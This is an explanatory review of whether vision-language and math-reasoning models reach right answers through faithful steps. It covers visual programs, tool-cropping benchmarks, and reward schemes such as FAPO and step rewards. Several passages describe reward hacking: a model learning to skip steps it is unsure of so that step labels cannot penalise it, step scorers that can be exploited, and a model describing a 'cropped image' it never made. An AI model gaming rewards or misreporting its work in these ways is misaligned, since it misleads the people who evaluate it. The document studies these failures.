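Language models now answer DROP questions from prompts. *Fusion is the New Mutation* (2026) describes an automatic search for workflows, which are sequences of prompts and model calls. Its best DROP workflow sorts each question into a type, such as counting or comparison, and uses a strategy for that type. It scored 84.0% on a validation set. MTMSN, the model without modules from the earlier comparisons, scored 72.8 on the full validation set, though the two tests probably differ in their questions. The search picked this workflow because it had the highest validation score, so 84.0% is probably slightly too high. Amazon's report *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) also includes a DROP test. The Nova models write out their reasoning first, but the score covers only the answers.

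Many models score close to the maximum on CLEVR, according to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), although many of them lost a lot of accuracy on the changed colour combinations of CLEVR-CoGenT. Researchers now also build other tests from CLEVR. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes two counting questions about the same scene, runs their gold programs to confirm both counts, and then asks which count is larger, or asks for their difference or sum. The test stores the true counts as well as the final answer, which can reveal counting mistakes even when the final answer is right. For example, a model that counts four cubes and two spheres in a scene with five and three still gets the difference right.

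A high CLEVR score does not show that a model counts reliably. *Counting Circuits* (2026) gave three popular vision-language models pictures of one to ten dots, polygons or realistic objects. All three did far worse than people, who can do the task without error. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that even the best model it tested had only modest accuracy, and that models had more trouble when a picture mixed several kinds of object.

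### Modules that the answers cannot change

A visual program can leave the counting to ordinary code. VisProg, introduced in *Visual Programming* (2022), gives the language model GPT-3 a few example programs and has it write a new one for each question. The steps call existing vision models and image-processing functions. According to the survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), ViperGPT writes Python, so counting, sorting and conditional logic run exactly.

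For "All the dogs are black", such a program could be

`all(d.verify_property("dog", "black") for d in image.find("dog"))`

Here `find` calls an object detector, and `verify_property` calls a vision model that checks one attribute of one object. The detector isn't trained on the answers to these questions, so it can't learn to return only the black dogs, as a `find` trained on them could. It also receives only the word "dog", whereas the contextual vectors from LXMERT could carry "black" too.

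The program writer can still give one module another's work by calling `find("black dog")`. A reader can see this in the code, but could not see it when the extra information was hidden in a vector.

Frozen modules also make mistakes that don't change the answer. Suppose a program checks whether every dog in a photograph is black, and the photograph shows a black dog and a brown one. If the detector misses the black dog, the program still correctly returns False. If it misses both, `all` runs on an empty list and incorrectly returns True. Training does not reinforce the lucky correct answer, but someone who reads the program as an explanation would still be wrong about which dogs the detector found.

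### The errors that remain

Researchers disagree about whether most remaining errors come from the programs or from the vision models. The VisProg researchers inspected about 100 samples per task by hand. On GQA, wrong programs were the leading cause of error and affected 16% of samples. On NLVR, they estimated that a better question-answering module could improve performance by up to 24%. *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributed 58% of the errors in a preliminary evaluation of visual programs to faulty program logic. But *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reported very few wrong programs among 100 hand-inspected examples each from GQA, NLVR2 and Open Images, and attributed the errors mainly to the vision models.

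The first and last of these studies both examined VisProg on GQA, so the change most likely came from a better language model writing the programs. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that ViperGPT's results changed with the model that wrote the code. ViperGPT also depended on its detector, and did well on two logic tasks because the detector found all the digits or shapes.

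Such counts can miss programs that are wrong but return the right answer, the same fault as a spurious equation on DROP. *Visual Program Distillation with Template-Based Augmentation* (2024) cites ViUniT, a system whose developers found a 36% gap between answer accuracy and program accuracy.

Some systems also have an equivalent of `extract-answer`, the module that let the text network skip its program. *PropTest* (2024) notes that visual-programming systems often pass the question to an end-to-end vision-language model when the code crashes. PropTest runs automatic tests on a program's output and can also use that model when a test fails. The fallback isn't trained with the modules, so it can't take training signal away from them. But it doesn't use the program's steps, so the printed program doesn't explain its answers.

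### Tuning the program writer on answers

In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*, Khan, BG and colleagues (2024) kept the vision models frozen and trained only the program writer, CodeLlama-7B. In each round the model wrote programs for about 10,000 GQA questions. The researchers ran the programs and fine-tuned the model on those that returned the right answer.

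The method is closer to MML than to hard EM. Averaged over the sampled programs, the first update of a round for a question q is proportional to

Σ P(z | q) · ∇log P(z | q), summed over programs z that return the right answer

This is the MML update multiplied by the probability that the model answers correctly, so it also reinforces faulty programs with lucky answers.

Accuracy on GQA rose from 50.0% to 59.2%. GPT-3.5-turbo, a larger model that wrote programs without this training, reached 53.9%. However, simply repeating the rounds eventually made the programs worse. Khan and colleagues explain that the model was sometimes rewarded for a program that was "right for the wrong reasons" and then learned to reason the same way.

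To stop the decline, they looked for question types on which training accuracy was falling. For each type, they corrected one faulty program by hand and showed the model the corrected version as an example whenever a question of that type came up. With these few corrections, the model improved on nearly all of about 100 question types.

The model also transferred to VQAv2, another dataset of questions about photographs, where accuracy rose from 46.6% to 61.0% without further training. Khan and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct, so it is unclear how many programs reached the right answer through correct reasoning.

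The vision models can be tuned too. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* reports that optimising the models VisProg calls reduced errors by 6% on GQA, 7% on NLVR2 and 24% on Open Images. This tuning gives up the guarantee that frozen modules provide. If it relies only on answers, a detector could drift as trained modules did, and fewer wrong answers would not rule this out.

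### Crops that miss the object

Newer vision-language models decide when to use an image tool. A model may crop part of a large photograph, look at the enlarged crop and then answer. The tool crops exactly the region the model selects, but the model can select the wrong region or ignore the crop.

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CodeV* on V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs. For each correct answer a model gave, they showed GPT-4o the question and the model's crops and asked whether any crop showed a relevant object. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers passed, and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Thyme scored in single digits because it rarely used the tools, and it often wrote about a "cropped image" that it had never made.

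A failure does not mean the model guessed, because these models also see the whole photograph and may have found the object there. Hou and colleagues think text cues such as the answer options also help. Either way, the answer did not come from the crop shown to the reader.

Hou and colleagues then trained their own 7-billion-parameter model, CodeV, with a reward for both the answer and the tool use:

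R = λ_acc · r_acc + λ_tool · r_tool

Here r_acc scores the answer, r_tool is the average score of the tool outputs, and the λs are weights, with the larger one on the answer. A second model scores each tool output by whether it gives useful evidence for the question. This second model is not given the code or the written reasoning, so the model being trained can't raise this score by describing its crops well.

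CodeV used tools faithfully about 1.3 to 2 times as often as the other models that relied on them. When rewarded only for its answers, the same starting model drifted towards reasoning in text without tools. Adding the tool reward also raised the average score from 51.2 to 54.2 on reasoning benchmarks and from 67.5 to 69.7 on perception benchmarks. On NLVR2, by contrast, the most faithful module network was less accurate than the basic one.

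The gain in faithfulness is probably somewhat overstated, because the test measures nearly the same thing as the reward. Both check only what a crop contains, not whether the model used it.

### Wrong working behind right answers

A language model that solves a mathematics problem in text can write anything, instead of choosing from a list of candidate equations like the set Z. Many different texts end in the same number.

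In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check step by step how open Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models solved problems from three sets of competition mathematics. The checkers marked a correct answer as a false positive if the working skipped essential steps or contained errors in logic, calculation or the understanding of a concept. They ignored slips that did not matter.

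Two examples show why the mistakes did not change the answers. In one problem, the model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It computed the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but both round down to 3. In another, it had to find the last digit of a tower of powers of 24. It misread the tower's height, but any such tower with at least two levels ends in 6. In each case the last operation discards information, as "take the largest" does with field goals.

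False positives were more common on harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower false-positive rate than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. Sampling up to 256 solutions and selecting one with a reward model did not remove the false positives.

The problem is worse for pass@N, which counts a question as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer. A faulty approach that gets the right answer by luck once in a hundred attempts has about a 92% chance of getting it at least once in 256 attempts.

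In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to look for flawed steps in correct solutions from three models, and it found them in 20% to 40% of the solutions. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, but the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed around 30%. On a separate test, 85% of the solutions Qwen3-32B flagged were flawed, and it caught 91% of the flawed ones.

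These rates come from open models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues did not test models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

The usual training method for such models, GRPO, explains why the flawed share can stay constant. The model writes a group of solutions to one question, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The weight of a solution in the update is

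A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A sound solution and a lucky one get the same weight. Ding and colleagues train a small model to find flawed steps and, by default, reduce the reward of a flawed but correct solution from 1 to 0. In invented groups of eight solutions, the weights come out as follows:

| Sound, flawed but correct, wrong | Answer reward: sound | Answer reward: flawed | FAPO: sound | FAPO: flawed |
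|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.98 | +0.54 |
| 3, 2, 3 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +1.15 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 2 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.90 | −0.30 |

FAPO still encourages flawed solutions early in training, when most answers are wrong, and discourages them once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. Ding and colleagues intend this because they found that flawed solutions help a weak model start learning. Starting hard EM with MML serves a similar purpose.

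With FAPO, the share of a 32-billion-parameter model's correct answers that came from flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 10.9% to 1.7% on the 2025 problems. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.4% in the 2024 set and from 29.5% to 33.5% in the 2025 set. On multiple-choice science questions, the flawed share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. A choice among a few options constrains the reasoning much less than an exact number does, as was also true of the true-or-false labels in NLVR2.

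Qwen3-32B supplied the labels for the flaw detector and also judged the results, so part of the gain may be adaptation to that judge. Ding and colleagues also checked 20 correct solutions per model by hand on each test. Fewer were flawed with FAPO on every test (two instead of four on the 2024 problems, for example), but the samples are too small to confirm the size of the effect.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares step rewards with answer rewards. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is very small, trained on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. The step reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the worked solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps.

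| Reward | Answer accuracy (1,319 questions) | Share of valid reasoning (45 questions) | Difference in length from the worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.64 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.49 |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.49 |

Step rewards raised answer accuracy by about ten points. But the model trained on step rewards alone had the lowest share of valid reasoning, and its solutions were long and often contradicted themselves. Palandye and colleagues claim higher step validity for this model in their abstract, but they probably meant the one trained on a mix of step and answer rewards, which had the highest share. Validity was measured on only 45 questions, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.40 is ten valid solutions against eighteen. The proportions of the mix also matter, since a reward with only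 10% on steps gave 49.3% accuracy, lower than rewarding answers alone.

Palandye and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, which found that supervising the intermediate steps substantially reduced reasoning errors on mathematics word problems.

Labels on steps can thus help language models, as they helped modules, but a model that writes its own steps can also avoid the labels by skipping steps. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the share of steps that were correct before the first error, the model learned to write only the steps it was confident about. A module network can't skip steps when its program is given, because a label on `find-num` applies whenever the program calls `find-num`.

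The model that scores the steps can also be wrong. According to *VeriGate* (2026), checking the final answer is reliable but gives no information about the steps, while a trained step scorer gives more detailed feedback but can be biased or exploited.

### Steps that the answer does not depend on

Even a perfect check of written steps shows only that the steps are sound. A language model generates its answer after those steps, but it can also use the question itself and whatever it learned in training, so the answer may not depend on the steps.

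Wang and colleagues report an extreme case. Llama-3.1-70B answered an AIME problem under seven headings, such as "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes", without deriving or calculating anything, yet its final answer, 245, was correct. The model may have calculated the answer internally or remembered it from its training data, but the written steps don't show which.

Running code strengthens the link between the written steps and the answer. In *Vis2State* (2026), a language model writes an explicit description of a visual puzzle, and a program computes the answer from it. On all four benchmarks, this was more accurate than the same model using only image inspection or only code. The program's result depends on the description, just as the simplest `count` depends on its attention map, but the description can still be wrong. On one benchmark, 43.6% of the errors came from describing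 the puzzle wrongly or inferring the wrong rule.

In either kind of system, a researcher can test whether the answer depends on an intermediate value by changing that value. If someone changes a count from 3 to 4 in the description that a program reads, the program will compute with 4. If someone makes the same change in a written solution and lets the model continue, the model may use the 4, correct it or ignore it.
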